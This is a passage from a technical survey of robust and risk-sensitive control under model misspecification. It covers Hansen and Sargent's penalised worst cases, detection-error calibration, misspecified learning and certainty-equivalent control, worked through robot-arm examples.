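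If g = 0, then before the sensor reports, planning to use the metal grip guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3. Planning to use the glass grip guarantees nothing, since there may be no glass cups, so the robot should plan to use the metal grip. If g = 1, the metal grip still guarantees only 1/3, because there may be no plastic cups. The glass grip now guarantees 2/3, because the probability that the cup is glass or plastic is exactly 2/3, so the robot should plan to use the glass grip instead. The best grip for a cup that isn't plastic therefore depends on what the robot would have earned from a plastic one.

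A robot that conditions each distribution on the sensor's report and then recalculates the worst case loses this information. It finds that the probability of metal is at least 1/3 and that of glass could be zero, so it always chooses the metal grip. When g = 1, it therefore abandons its original plan.

Kosoy and Appel keep the robot consistent by attaching a constant to each distribution. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent removes them from the distribution without rescaling the rest, and adds their probability times their payoff to the constant. If that payoff is g = 1, a distribution that gives glass probability q is left with weights of 1/3 on metal and q on glass, and a constant of 2/3 − q. The metal grip is then worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, which can be as low as 1/3, and the glass grip is worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3. Kosoy and Appel then rescale the whole belief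 to keep a plan's value on the original scale, which doesn't change the choice.

This resembles Whittle's past stress and Hansen and Sargent's commitment. An agent that evaluates a plan once by its worst case and wants to keep to it must remember more than an ordinary posterior distribution. For bounded payoffs, Hansen and Sargent's penalised worst case also fits Kosoy and Appel's format if each altered model is included in the set with its entropy penalty as its constant.

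The agents have to remember different things, though. Whittle's agent minimises the expected exponential of cost, which is a sum over possible histories. Histories that an observation has ruled out contribute a fixed amount to this sum, whatever the agent does next, so it can forget their payoffs and remember only the costs already incurred in the histories that remain possible. An infra-Bayesian agent generally has to remember the payoffs in the ruled-out histories too, because its worst case depends on both groups of histories together, as in the cup example, where fewer glass cups mean more plastic ones.

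The parallel doesn't extend to Hansen and Sargent's version without commitment, which starts a new worst case each period and so loses the consistency that Kosoy and Appel's update preserves. The infra-Bayesian update also doesn't by itself produce a single state estimate that a planner could treat as certain. Whittle obtained such an estimate from the linear dynamics, quadratic cost and normal noise.

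### Nonlinear systems with a distrusted model

Hammoud and colleagues extend Whittle's method to nonlinear systems by repeated approximation. Their algorithm starts with a trial sequence of states and actions. It treats the dynamics and the sensor as linear and the cost as quadratic near this sequence, solves Whittle's problem, moves the sequence part of the way towards the solution and repeats. Once the robot is moving, the algorithm uses each new reading to update the past stress, compute the worst-case state and adjust the action.

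Jordana and colleagues start instead from the game against an opponent, which is equivalent to risk-sensitive control only in the linear-quadratic case. Their opponent chooses the whole sequence of states, past and future, and is penalized for any departure from the model or the sensor readings. The algorithm uses Newton's method, which solves equations by successive linear approximations, and the computation per Newton step grows linearly with the number of time steps. This makes it a candidate for model-predictive control, where the robot has to replan many times a second.

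They prove that, under technical conditions, the algorithm converges to a point where no small change in either player's choices has a first-order effect. Such a point need not be a saddle point, and even a saddle point may be only local. For example, if an arm could go around either side of an obstacle, the result can depend on the trial sequence. Whittle's exact separation thus serves here as a method of calculation and no longer guarantees that the worst-case estimate leads to the best action.

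### Nonlinear systems with a trusted model

An agent that trusts its model can more simply work out the best rule for an agent that sees the state, then apply it to an ordinary estimate of the state. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much worse this can do than the best use of the same readings. The estimate can be the conditional mean, the most likely state, or the last reading.

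Their theorem covers tasks with a fixed number of steps. It assumes that the cost per step is bounded and that a best rule exists for the fully observed system. A small difference between two states must also make only a small difference to the cost and to the distribution of the next state. Finally, the expected estimation error must be at most some finite η, whatever the record of readings.

In the simplest example, the sensor is never wrong by more than r, and the agent treats the latest reading as the true state. The loss is at most a constant times r, so it approaches zero as r does. The constant depends on how sharply the costs, the dynamics and the value function change with the state.

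Suppose the arm follows the dynamics of the running example for ten steps, with no penalty for movement and a penalty at each step equal to the distance from the target, capped at 100. The theorem limits the loss to 54r, or 5.4 if r = 0.1. For the same r, the true limit is 0.81, because the agent cancels 0.9 times the reading instead of 0.9 times the state, so each of the nine later positions is off by at most 0.09. The theorem's bound is valid but loose, as one would expect of a result that uses so little information about the system.

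The original linear-quadratic problem doesn't satisfy these assumptions, because a quadratic cost has no upper limit. The theorem therefore doesn't include the separation principle, under which the loss is exactly zero, as a special case. It also assumes the model is correct, so an unmodelled tilt in the camera could produce errors far larger than η.

Bozkurt and colleagues add that an agent using this rule will never take an action just to find out the state, even when that would be worthwhile, because the rule was made for an agent that already sees the state.

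## How much doubt, and about what

A robust agent must choose a value for θ before it can plan, and the choice makes a large difference. In the running example with c = 1, the permissible values give gains between 0.525 and almost 0.9. The agent also has to decide which errors in its model to guard against.

### A penalty or a fixed limit

The agent can restrict its imagined opponent by putting a price on departures from the approximating model, or by forbidding departures beyond a fixed size. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* presents both as cases of one formula, in which the agent values an action at

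min over p of [expected value under p + charge(p)]

The penalty on a model p is θ times its relative entropy. A limit is equivalent to a penalty of zero on every model inside the permitted set and an infinite penalty on every model outside it.

A fixed limit on relative entropy and a penalty on it respond differently to the stakes. Suppose again that the model gives the cup a probability of 0.1 of slipping, and that the agent allows a relative entropy of at most 0.044. The opponent then raises the probability to 0.2, whether holding the cup is worth 10 or 1. With a penalty of θ = 5, the robust probability was 0.45 when holding the cup was worth 10 and 0.12 when it was worth 1. If the task is to drop the cup, the opponent uses the same limit to lower the probability to 0.024. So when there are only two outcomes, a forecaster with a fixed limit needs to know which one is worse, but not by how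 much. With three or more outcomes, the size of the differences matters again, because the opponent has to divide its allowance among the outcomes.

A penalty comes with a guarantee instead. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) shows that the expected value under an alternative model is at least the worst-case value minus the penalty for that alternative. The worst-case value of holding the cup was 7.5 with θ = 5. If the true probability of a slip is 0.3, the relative entropy is 0.154, so the guaranteed value is 7.5 − 5 × 0.154, or about 6.7. The actual expected value is 7. A lower θ reduces the worst-case value, but the guarantee then falls more slowly as the model gets worse.

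Decisions over time give another reason to prefer a penalty. An agent with one limit for a whole task may want to abandon its plan halfway, because what it feared earlier affects how much of the limit remains. To prevent this, its set of models must be *rectangular*, which means that if the set allows one departure after one history and another after a different history, it must also allow both together. But a limit on the total counts each departure only in proportion to the probability of reaching it, so it permits enormous departures after unlikely histories. A set that combines all of these hardly restricts the opponent. Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, give this as their reason for using a penalty, which the agent can apply afresh at every step.

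### How long the error would stay hidden

Hansen and Sargent choose θ by asking how easily data could distinguish the worst-case model from the approximating model. Suppose a statistician has a record of T steps, considers the two models equally likely beforehand, and picks whichever makes the record more probable. The *detection-error probability* is the chance of picking the wrong one. It is 0.5 when the models are identical, and it falls towards zero as they differ more or the record grows.

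A steady push gives the simplest case. Let the noise ε be normal with a variance of one, and let its mean be 0 under one model and w under the other. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

w (ε₁ + … + ε_T) − T w²/2

which is positive when the average draw exceeds w/2. Take w = 0.1 and T = 100. If the true mean is 0, the average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it exceeds 0.05 by chance with a probability of 0.31. By symmetry, the statistician is wrong equally often when the true mean is 0.1. In general

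detection-error probability = Φ(−w√T / 2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is less than z. With 400 steps the error is 0.16, and with 1,000 it is 0.06.

This formula is only a rough guide in the running example, because the worst-case shift grows with the state. The two models differ in a single coefficient, and the statistician picks the model whose coefficient is closer to the estimate. The table gives approximate error probabilities for this test, with c = 1 and the arm following the robust rule for each θ.

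| θ | Gain | Worst-case shift | Error after 100 steps | Error after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.544 | 0.029x | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.565 | 0.059x | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.613 | 0.129x | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.694 | 0.243x | 0.10 | under 0.01 |

An agent with 100 steps of experience that wants an error of 0.25 should use θ = 5. With 400 steps it should use about 10, because it would probably have detected the larger shift that θ = 5 allows. An agent with 400 steps and θ = 3 is guarding against a model that its data have almost ruled out.

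Hansen and Sargent apply the method to a small model of monetary policy by Laurence Ball. With 147 observations, a θ of 25 gives a detection-error probability of 0.25, and they consider it reasonable for a central bank to guard against model errors that are this hard to detect. The 25 cannot be compared with the 5 in the table because θ depends on the units of the objective. An agent that doubles its objective has to double θ to keep the same rule. The detection-error probability has no units, so a designer can use the same value across problems, but choosing 0.25 over, say, 0.1 is still a matter of judgement.

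### Events the model rules out

Relative entropy suits this kind of calibration because a bound on it admits only models that a finite record cannot distinguish with certainty from the approximating model. The bound excludes models that allow events with zero probability under the approximating model, since one such event would prove the approximating model wrong. The agent therefore cannot take such events into account.

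Suppose the cup can also crack, which is worth −100. If the model gives cracking a probability of zero, exponential tilting multiplies that zero by a large number, so the robust probability is still zero. If the model gives it one chance in a million, then with θ = 5 tilting multiplies that by exp(20), or about 485 million, and the robust probability of a crack is 0.9995 after normalization. The agent's plan therefore depends on whether the forecaster wrote down zero or one in a million, and few data sets could support that distinction. A fixed limit of 0.044 is less sensitive here and would raise one in a million to about 0.6%.

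A deterministic forecaster gives the opponent nothing to reweight unless the designer adds noise around its prediction. But the robust gain depends on c²/θ, where c is the noise level, so by choosing c the designer also chooses the amount of doubt.

*Wasserstein distance* avoids this problem. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so it requires a distance between outcomes, but the distributions don't have to overlap. If one forecast puts all its probability on 4 and another puts all of it on 4.5, they are infinitely far apart in relative entropy but 0.5 apart in Wasserstein distance.

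In the running example, let the opponent move each outcome y to a new place y′ and pay θ(y′ − y)². It then maximises P y′² − θ(y′ − y)², so its best choice is y′ = θy/(θ − P), and the result is worth D y², where

D = θP / (θ − P)

This is the D of the entropy game with c = 1. The average of y² is m² + c², where m is the forecast, and the planner influences only m. With θ = 5 the gain is therefore 0.613 at every noise level, including zero. As in Simon and Theil's problem, the rule no longer depends on the size of the noise, and doubt can still be expressed when the forecaster outputs only a single point.

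The designer now has to choose how to measure the distance between outcomes. Centimetres work for the position of a gripper, but the list of numbers with which *V-JEPA 2* summarises an image has no natural unit. Wasserstein distance is also less closely tied to how much data it takes to detect an error. A shift of 0.1 in the next state has the same Wasserstein distance whatever the noise, but detecting it takes hundreds of steps with c = 1 and only one with c = 0.01.

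### Doubt among models and doubt about all of them

An agent may have several specific models in mind and also suspect that none of them is right. Hansen and Sargent call these specific models *structured*, and each has a few parameters with a clear meaning. The *unstructured* models are unspecified ones close to the structured models. In their 2019 paper, the opponent can use any structured model without penalty, but incurs a penalty for an unstructured one based on its distance from the nearest structured model.

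Suppose the agent considers 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 plausible values of the coefficient in the running example. A coefficient of 1.0 is then 0.05 from the nearest structured model, compared with 0.1 from the single approximating model. At a state of 10, this reduces its relative entropy from 0.5 to 0.125 per step, so the opponent's penalty for using it is a quarter of what it was.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derived a model of this two-level doubt from axioms about choice. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* explains, their agent makes a robust evaluation around each structured model and then combines the evaluations. The way it combines them reflects its attitude to ambiguity, which is separate from its fear of misspecification.

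The difference between the two doubts can be large. Hansen and Miao show that the relative entropy of a joint distribution over parameters and outcomes splits into a part for the prior and a part for the likelihood, so an agent can distrust either. Suppose an agent gives equal prior weight to two models, one with a 0.05 probability that the cup slips and the other with 0.15, and holding the cup is worth 10. If the agent distrusts only the prior, it compares expected values of 9.5 and 8.5. With θ = 5, the opponent multiplies the odds of the worse model by exp(0.2), or 1.22, which raises the forecast probability of a slip from 0.1 to only 0.105. That forecast can't exceed 0.15, however low θ is. If the agent instead distrusts the combined forecast of 0.1, the opponent can raise it to 0.45 with the same θ.

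Hansen and Miao also found that the effect of a fixed penalty on changing the prior depends on the time step. If a robot makes decisions ten times as often, each decision matters about a tenth as much, but a given change to the prior still has the same relative entropy. With θ fixed, the opponent's odds factor would fall from 1.22 to 1.02, and in the limit of continuous time the doubt would vanish. The designer therefore has to shrink this θ in proportion to the time step. Doubt about the likelihood needs no such correction, because a shorter step also provides less information about which model is true.

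### Objections to worst-case reasoning

Christopher Sims objected in 2001 that minimax reasoning can become a substitute for thinking about priors. An agent that follows a robust rule behaves as if it believed the worst-case model, though its designer may never have checked whether that belief is sensible. A partial reply is to check it with the test that opens *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2016). The test comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who held in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if the least favourable distribution is itself reasonable given what one believes. With θ = 5, the running example passes if the designer finds a coefficient of about 1.03 credible, but the example of the cup that cracks with probability 0.9995 fails. Applying the test requires the judgement about probabilities that Sims said was missing, so this reply concedes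 much of his point.

Andrew Levin and John Williams objected to building the set of models to guard against around a single model, because the serious alternatives may lie outside that set. Historical data may not show which alternatives are serious. In *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Vansteenberghe (2026) recalls Sargent's 1976 demonstration that two models can fit equally well under the current policy and differ only in which relationships would still hold if the policy changed.

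The robot arm has the same problem. Suppose it has always used the ordinary rule, u = −0.525x. The approximating model then predicts a next state of 0.375x on average. A rival model in which the coefficient on the state is 1.95 and the motor is three times as strong makes the same prediction, because 1.95 − 3 × 0.525 is also 0.375. No amount of data from this rule can separate the two models. If the owner now lowers the gain to 0.3 to spare the motor, the first model predicts a stable 0.6x and the second an unstable 1.05x. Under the new rule, the rival's prediction differs from the approximating model's by 0.45x, and its relative entropy is about twelve times that of the worst-case shift at θ = 5. The penalty therefore treats the rival as remote, even though it fits all the data as well as the approximating model does. For rivals that the agent can name, Hansen and Sargent's 2016 paper expands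 the neighbourhood to include chosen parametric alternatives and unnamed models close to them.

Another complaint is that robust rules are too aggressive, whereas Brainard recommended caution when the multiplier is uncertain. Hansen and Sargent trace the aggressiveness to slow, persistent errors. Under the ordinary rule, a steady push of 1 on the arm produces a loss of about 3.3 per step, compared with about 0.67 for a push that alternates between 1 and −1. The opponent therefore makes the disturbances persistent, and the agent responds with a higher gain. The robust rule narrows the gap by reducing the loss from the steady push to 2.7 and raising the loss from the alternating one to 0.83. The central bank in Ball's model similarly moves interest rates more strongly under a robust rule.

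Alexei Onatski and Noah Williams argued in 2003 that such rules are aggressive because they put too much weight on uncertainty about slow movements. When they estimated the uncertainty from data, the case for aggressive policy weakened. On this view, the aggressiveness comes from an unstructured penalty that doesn't account for which errors are likely. An agent that is mainly uncertain about its motor should therefore use a set of models that differ mainly in how the motor behaves.

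### Learning with the wrong set of models

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) describes where learning can end when all of an agent's models are wrong. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, the agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and it gives weight only to the models with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, measured on the data that action produces. If the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) applies the same concept to problems in which actions change a lasting state, and measures fit over the states and actions that occur in the long run.

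The straining motor shows how this happens. Suppose the arm starts each attempt 10 from its target, and a command of u moves it by u − 0.08u², so that a command of 5 moves it by 3. The agent believes the movement is bu for some constant b. Its loss is u² plus the square of the remaining distance, so it chooses the command 10b/(1 + b²). If it begins with b = 1, it commands 5 and estimates from the result that b is 0.6. It then commands 4.4, revises b to 0.65, and eventually settles at a command of 4.53 with b = 0.64. The command that actually minimizes the loss is 3.41. Once settled, the agent loses about 71.1 on each attempt instead of 68.2, even though its forecasts are right on average.

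Learning may never settle. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study an agent that draws one model at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, a method called *Thompson sampling*. For example, a firm might have two models of demand, one implying that a high price is best and the other that a low price is best. If each price produces sales that support the model used to choose it, the firm eventually stays with one price, possibly the wrong one, and which one depends on chance. If each price produces sales that count against the model used to choose it, the firm keeps switching between the two prices forever. If one model fits better at both prices, the firm settles on that model, though the price it implies may still be wrong.

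An agent can keep a wrong model even if it compares that model with outside competitors. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that replaces its model when a competitor fits the data sufficiently better, and finds that some wrong models survive against every competitor. At a command of 4.53, the true model of the motor fits the data no better than the linear one.

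### Doubt that responds to the data

A fixed θ doesn't change when the model starts to fail. In Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, the agent updates its beliefs about its structured models by Bayes' rule and adjusts θ according to how well those models explain the past. The adjustment uses a log-likelihood ratio, which compares the best structured model with the best-fitting distribution from a much wider set. In the notation used here, Lanzani's main rule is

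θ = k / (average log-likelihood ratio per observation)

where k is a constant. If a structured model fits perfectly, the average falls to zero and θ grows without limit, so the agent ends up trusting its model. If every structured model is wrong about the data, the average settles at the relative entropy between the truth and the best of them, and some doubt remains for good.

Lanzani's simplest example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The agent considers two models, one with a probability of heads of 0.9 and the other 0.4. Each round it can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out and get 0. The relative entropy of the truth from the 0.9 model is 0.311, and from the 0.4 model 0.081, so a Bayesian agent comes to believe the 0.4 model and bets on tails. It expects to gain 0.2 a round but loses 0.2 on average.

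With Lanzani's rule, θ settles at k/0.081. The robust value of betting on tails under the 0.4 model is −θ ln(0.6 exp(−1/θ) + 0.4 exp(1/θ)), which is negative when θ is below about 2.47. The agent therefore doesn't bet when k is below 0.2. Its model is still wrong, but the model's poor fit to the coin's past flips keeps the agent from betting on it.

If the agent's behaviour settles, where it ends up depends on how its doubt responds to evidence. A lenient agent, whose doubt fades faster than the average log-likelihood ratio warrants, reaches a Berk-Nash equilibrium, like the Bayesian who bets on tails. A demanding agent, which treats small early failures as serious, ends up planning for the worst of all the models that its own models don't rule out. Lanzani's rule leads to a robust best reply with a θ between these extremes. Under certain conditions, and for a suitable k, it also meets two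 standards. In the long run, the agent does almost as well as its safest action guarantees, even when its models are wrong, and almost as well as the best action when one of them is nearly right. Rules that are uniformly more lenient or more demanding fail one of these standards in some problems.

The agent's behaviour may also cycle. Lanzani considers a central bank whose model omits the fact that aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under a conservative policy the model fits well, so the bank's doubt fades and it adopts an aggressive policy. The model then fits badly, so the bank's doubt returns and it goes back to the conservative policy.

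Doubt doesn't always correct the underlying mistake. A buyer who fails to notice that sellers ask more for better goods already bids too low. Finding that the model fits badly makes the buyer even more reluctant to bid, because zero is the only safe bid. Lanzani's theorems assume that each outcome depends only on the current action, so they don't cover a robot arm whose position carries over from step to step.

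The straining motor is a harder case still, even though each attempt starts afresh. At a command of 4.53 the linear model predicts the movement correctly, so the average log-likelihood ratio falls to zero. Lanzani's agent then loses its doubt while still using the wrong command. Hansen and Sargent point out that detection-error probabilities can't reveal errors of this kind even in an infinite sample, because the model is wrong only about actions the agent doesn't take. A single command of 3.41 would move the arm by 2.48 rather than the 2.17 the model predicts, but the agent has no reason to try it.

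## Acting on an estimated model as if it were true

The agent with the straining motor went wrong because no linear equation described its arm. If the agent's set of models contains the true one, only the parameter values are uncertain, and more data will correct them. Plug-in control ignores this uncertainty and treats the estimates as exact. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved that in linear-quadratic problems, once the estimates are close enough, the resulting loss grows only with the square of their error.

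### Why the loss is a square

Suppose the running example has no noise and starts from a state of 1, and the agent has to estimate the coefficient, whose true value is 0.9. A rule with gain k then has a total cost of (1 + k²) / (1 − 0.95(0.9 − k)²).

| Estimate | Gain | Total cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.451 | 1.4884 | 0.0161 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 1.4723 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.564 | 1.4764 | 0.0040 |
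| 1.0 | 0.604 | 1.4886 | 0.0163 |

Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the loss to a quarter. The error in the gain only halves, from 0.079 to 0.039, but the cost is flat around the best gain, as it was around the best action in the small-noise example. The exact relation is

loss = (1 + 0.95P)(k − k*)² × Σ 0.95ᵗ xₜ²

where k* is the best gain, P is 1.472 as before, and the states are those that the agent's own rule produces. With an estimate of 1.0, the first action is off by 0.079, which costs 2.40 × 0.079², or 0.0149. The later, smaller errors add another 0.0014. Mania and colleagues build their proof on the undiscounted version of this formula. They first show that a small error in the model leads to a proportionally small error in P, and hence in the gain, and the formula then squares it.

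For small errors, the loss in this example is about 1.6 times the squared error. How fast the loss shrinks depends on the data. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) recall a classical result by Mann and Wald for a state that follows xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + noise. After T steps, the least-squares estimate of a has a variance of about (1 − a²)/T. If the agent watches the arm drift for 100 steps without acting, its estimate of a = 0.9 will have a standard error of about 0.044, and plug-in control will lose about 0.003 on average, or 0.2% of the total cost.

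Good control slows this learning down. Under the ordinary rule, the state shrinks to 0.375 of its value at each step instead of 0.9, so it stays nearer to zero and reveals less about the coefficient. The same 100 steps then leave an expected loss of about 0.014, more than four times as much. (This assumes that the agent knows the strength of its motor.)

### What the theorem guarantees

An earlier team, led by Sarah Dean and including Mania, Tu and Recht, had designed a robust controller that allows for errors in the estimated model. They proved that its loss is at most proportional to the error. The loss of plug-in control is at most proportional to the error squared, which is much smaller when the error is small. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√N with N samples, so the guaranteed loss falls like 1/N for plug-in control and like 1/√N for the robust design.

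The theorem assumes that the agent knows its objective and that its errors in estimating the coefficient on the state and the effect of the action are both small. The plug-in rule must also stabilise the true system, which means keeping the state from growing without limit. Claude-Nicolas Fiechter's 1997 analysis assumed this stability, while Mania and colleagues work out how small the errors must be to guarantee it.

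The answer is very small. With c = 1, no discounting and only the coefficient in doubt, the running example gives the following comparison:

| | Guaranteed limit on the loss | Largest error covered |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in control | about 1.3 million × error² | about 0.0009 |
| Dean's robust design | about 36 × error, plus smaller terms | about 0.08 |

The actual loss of plug-in control here is about 1.7 times the squared error. Mania and colleagues chose simple expressions over tight ones, so little can be learned about a particular system from their constants. On these figures, plug-in control has the better guarantee only when the error is below about 0.00003. Comparing two upper limits doesn't show which method performs better, but Dean's team had found the same pattern in experiments, where plug-in control did better with small errors and robust control did better with moderate ones.

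### When the error is not small

The running example tolerates estimation errors because the state shrinks even if the agent does nothing. Suppose instead that the true coefficient is 1.5, so the state grows by half at each step without control. The lowest possible cost from a state of 1 is then 2.60. The next table gives the loss of the plug-in rule and of Hansen and Sargent's robust rule for several estimates. The robust rule again uses θ = 5 and c = 1, but the losses leave out the noise.

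| Estimate | Loss of the plug-in rule | Loss of the robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 10.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | infinite | 11.3 |

An agent that estimates 0.8 acts too weakly to stop the state from growing. The state grows by 5% a step, so its square grows faster than the discount factor shrinks it, and the total cost is infinite. The square law, extrapolated from the loss at 1.4, would predict a loss of only about 2.4.

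The table also shows why caution can help. Small errors in either direction cause nearly equal losses, so they give no reason to lean one way. With larger errors, underestimating is much worse. An estimate that is 0.6 too low leads to a loss of 10.6, while one that is 0.6 too high leads to a loss of only 1.5. The robust rule guards against low estimates by acting more strongly, which adds 0.21 to the loss when the estimate is exactly right and more when it is too high. This protection isn't always worthwhile. If the estimate is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the average loss is 0.47 under the plug-in rule and 0.82 under the robust rule. The robust rule is worth using when there is a real chance of an error large enough to make the plug-in rule unstable.

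### Learning while acting

So far the agent has collected its data first and then fixed its rule. If it instead learns while controlling the system, its mistakes along the way add to its total cost. Its *regret* is that total cost minus the cost it would have expected had it known the true model from the start.

If both the coefficient and the strength of the motor are unknown, a fixed linear rule can't tell them apart, as the rival model with a coefficient of 1.95 showed. Acting on the current estimates may therefore never correct them. A simple remedy is to add a small random nudge to every action. If the nudges have variance v, they cost an amount proportional to vT over T steps. They also bring the squared estimation error down to about 1/(vT), so by the square law the agent loses about T × 1/(vT) = 1/v through its imperfect rule. The sum

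vT + 1/v

is lowest when v = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. Regret thus grows with the square root of time, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Mania and colleagues credit Mohamad Kazem Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues with first observing that plug-in control with random nudges achieves this.

For a robust design whose loss is proportional to the error, the second term becomes √(T/v). The agent then needs larger nudges, and the best guarantee from this calculation grows like T^(2/3). Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, whereas √T is 1,000. An agent can also achieve the √T rate by acting on the most favourable model that its data allow, but this requires solving a problem for which no efficient method is known.

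The nudges are unnecessary if the best rule already produces informative data. For example, if the agent knows the strength of its motor but not the coefficient, every movement of the state reveals something about the coefficient, even under the best rule. The squared error of the coefficient estimate after t steps is proportional to 1/t, so regret grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is about the natural logarithm of T. For a million steps, the sum is about 14.

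### Nonlinear systems with a known form

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, extend this last result to systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, φ) + noise

where the agent knows the function f but not the numbers φ. Earlier work had allowed f to be nonlinear in the state as long as φ entered linearly, and had usually reached only square-root regret. Here φ may enter nonlinearly too. For example, φ might contain the masses and lengths of a robot's parts, which appear in its equations of motion as products and ratios.

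The agent works in repeated episodes. It first follows an exploratory rule and uses the data to find a small region that very probably contains φ. It then follows the plug-in rule for its current estimate. After each episode, it moves the estimate slightly in the direction that would have reduced its prediction errors, without leaving the region. Wang and colleagues prove that its regret grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes.

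Their crucial assumption is that data from the best rule would identify every component of φ. An agent that is nearly right then gathers nearly as much information, so it can keep improving without experiments. The ordinary linear-quadratic problem does not satisfy this assumption when both the coefficient and the motor are unknown, and Wang and colleagues prove only a square-root guarantee for such cases.

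The dynamics and the available rules must also be smooth, and near the true φ, the best rule must change smoothly with the estimate. This excludes a robot that switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right when its estimate changes slightly. Expected costs must stay bounded even under a bad rule, and the exploratory rule must be able to identify φ. The agent must be able to compute the exact best rule for any estimate, which may be very hard.

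Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole, with two masses, a length and two friction coefficients unknown. The decision rule was a neural network, and the model was the standard equations of motion. Over 300 episodes, the average cost quickly approached that of a network trained on the true equations. Regret didn't follow the predicted logarithmic pattern, which the researchers attribute to noisy cost measurements and imperfect training of the network. The experiment supports plug-in control when the form of the equations is correct and only five numbers are unknown, which is a much easier case than a world model with millions of learned weights.

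### Fragile controllers

Mania and colleagues also prove the square law for an agent that observes the system only through a noisy sensor and combines an estimated model with an estimated Kalman filter. The law's constants matter much more in this setting because an optimal controller that relies on a Kalman filter can become unstable under a very small model error, as John Doyle showed in 1978.

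A controller's *gain margin* is the factor by which the motor's strength can exceed the agent's estimate before the system becomes unstable. In the running example, that factor is 3.6. In continuous time, every linear-quadratic controller that sees the full state has a guaranteed margin. Doyle proved that this guarantee does not hold when the controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state. The combination is still optimal for the model, but its margin can be arbitrarily small.

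Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, study what this means for learning. (LQG stands for linear-quadratic-Gaussian, the setting of the separation principle.) One of their examples, modelled on Doyle's, has two state variables:

- The first follows xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + yₜ + noise.
- The second follows yₜ₊₁ = 2yₜ + buₜ + the same noise.

The agent must estimate b, the strength of its motor, whose true value is 1. Its penalty per step is (x + y)² + σu², where u is its action, and it measures only x, with error variance σ. When σ is small, acting adds little to the penalty and the sensor is accurate, which should make the task easier.

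In fact it makes the controller fragile. With σ = 0.01, an agent that saw both variables could tolerate a motor about 10% stronger than it believed. With the sensor and the filter, the system becomes unstable if the motor is 0.1% stronger than believed. The aggressive controller cancels one kind of disturbance almost at once, but another fades by only about 9% per step, as do the filter's errors. When b is wrong, errors pass from the controller to the filter and back, and they build up because both remove them slowly.

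Lee and colleagues show that for small σ the loss from a given error in b grows like σ^(−3/2). When σ falls by a factor of 100, the loss rises by a factor of 1,000, even though the best achievable cost approaches a constant. The data become no more informative as σ shrinks, so the agent needs about 1,000 times as much data to reach the same loss. For small enough errors, the loss is still proportional to the square of the error, but the constant of proportionality grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

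The researchers call the example contrived but note that similar sensitivity occurs in real systems that respond strongly to some combinations of actions and weakly to others. They also find this sensitivity in a variant of the example that is stable without control.

### How much robust design can gain

If the model class is right and there is enough data, robust design can't improve much on plug-in control. Lee and colleagues consider every method that turns N recorded runs into a stabilising linear rule. Let S be the sensitivity of the cost to model errors, divided by the information each run provides about them. Once N is large enough, any method must lose at least S/(4N) on some system close to the true one, while plug-in control with maximum-likelihood estimates loses about S/(2N). Another method could therefore at best halve the loss, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the loss from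 plug-in control shrinks at the best possible rate as N grows.

This doesn't apply when data are scarce. A fixed robust rule that ignores the data may then do better, because its loss is limited while the plug-in rule may be unstable. A designer can get some of the advantages of both rules by requiring only that the chosen rule stabilise every model the data still allow. Dean's team tried such a design, and it did well when errors were small. Mania and colleagues explain that the plug-in rule already meets the requirement in that case, so the design returns it unchanged. A robust rule with a fixed θ stays just as cautious after the data have made the model accurate. In the running example, the rule with θ = 5 loses 0.020 however much data the agent has, whereas the plug-in rule's loss falls towards zero as data accumulate.

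In some systems, no controller design removes the fragility. Lee and colleagues analyse one whose sensor reading at first moves the wrong way when the agent acts. As a setting of the sensor approaches the point where part of the state becomes invisible, the loss from learning grows without limit, even relative to the best achievable cost. A different sensor is the better remedy, but choosing one may involve a compromise. In another of their examples, the sensor that gives the lowest control cost also makes the unknown coefficient harder to learn. The designer should give more weight to ease of learning when data are scarce and to control cost when there are more data.

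### An error that data cannot remove

All these results assume that the model class contains the true system. Lee and colleagues also consider a version of the Doyle-style example in which it doesn't. The motor may now push both state variables. The agent estimates the motor's effect on x but assumes that the effect on y is 1 + e, when it is really 1. With more data, the estimate for x converges to zero, its true value, leaving e as the only error. When σ is small, the loss is very sensitive to this error. It is proportional to e²σ^(−3/2), and more data doesn't reduce it.

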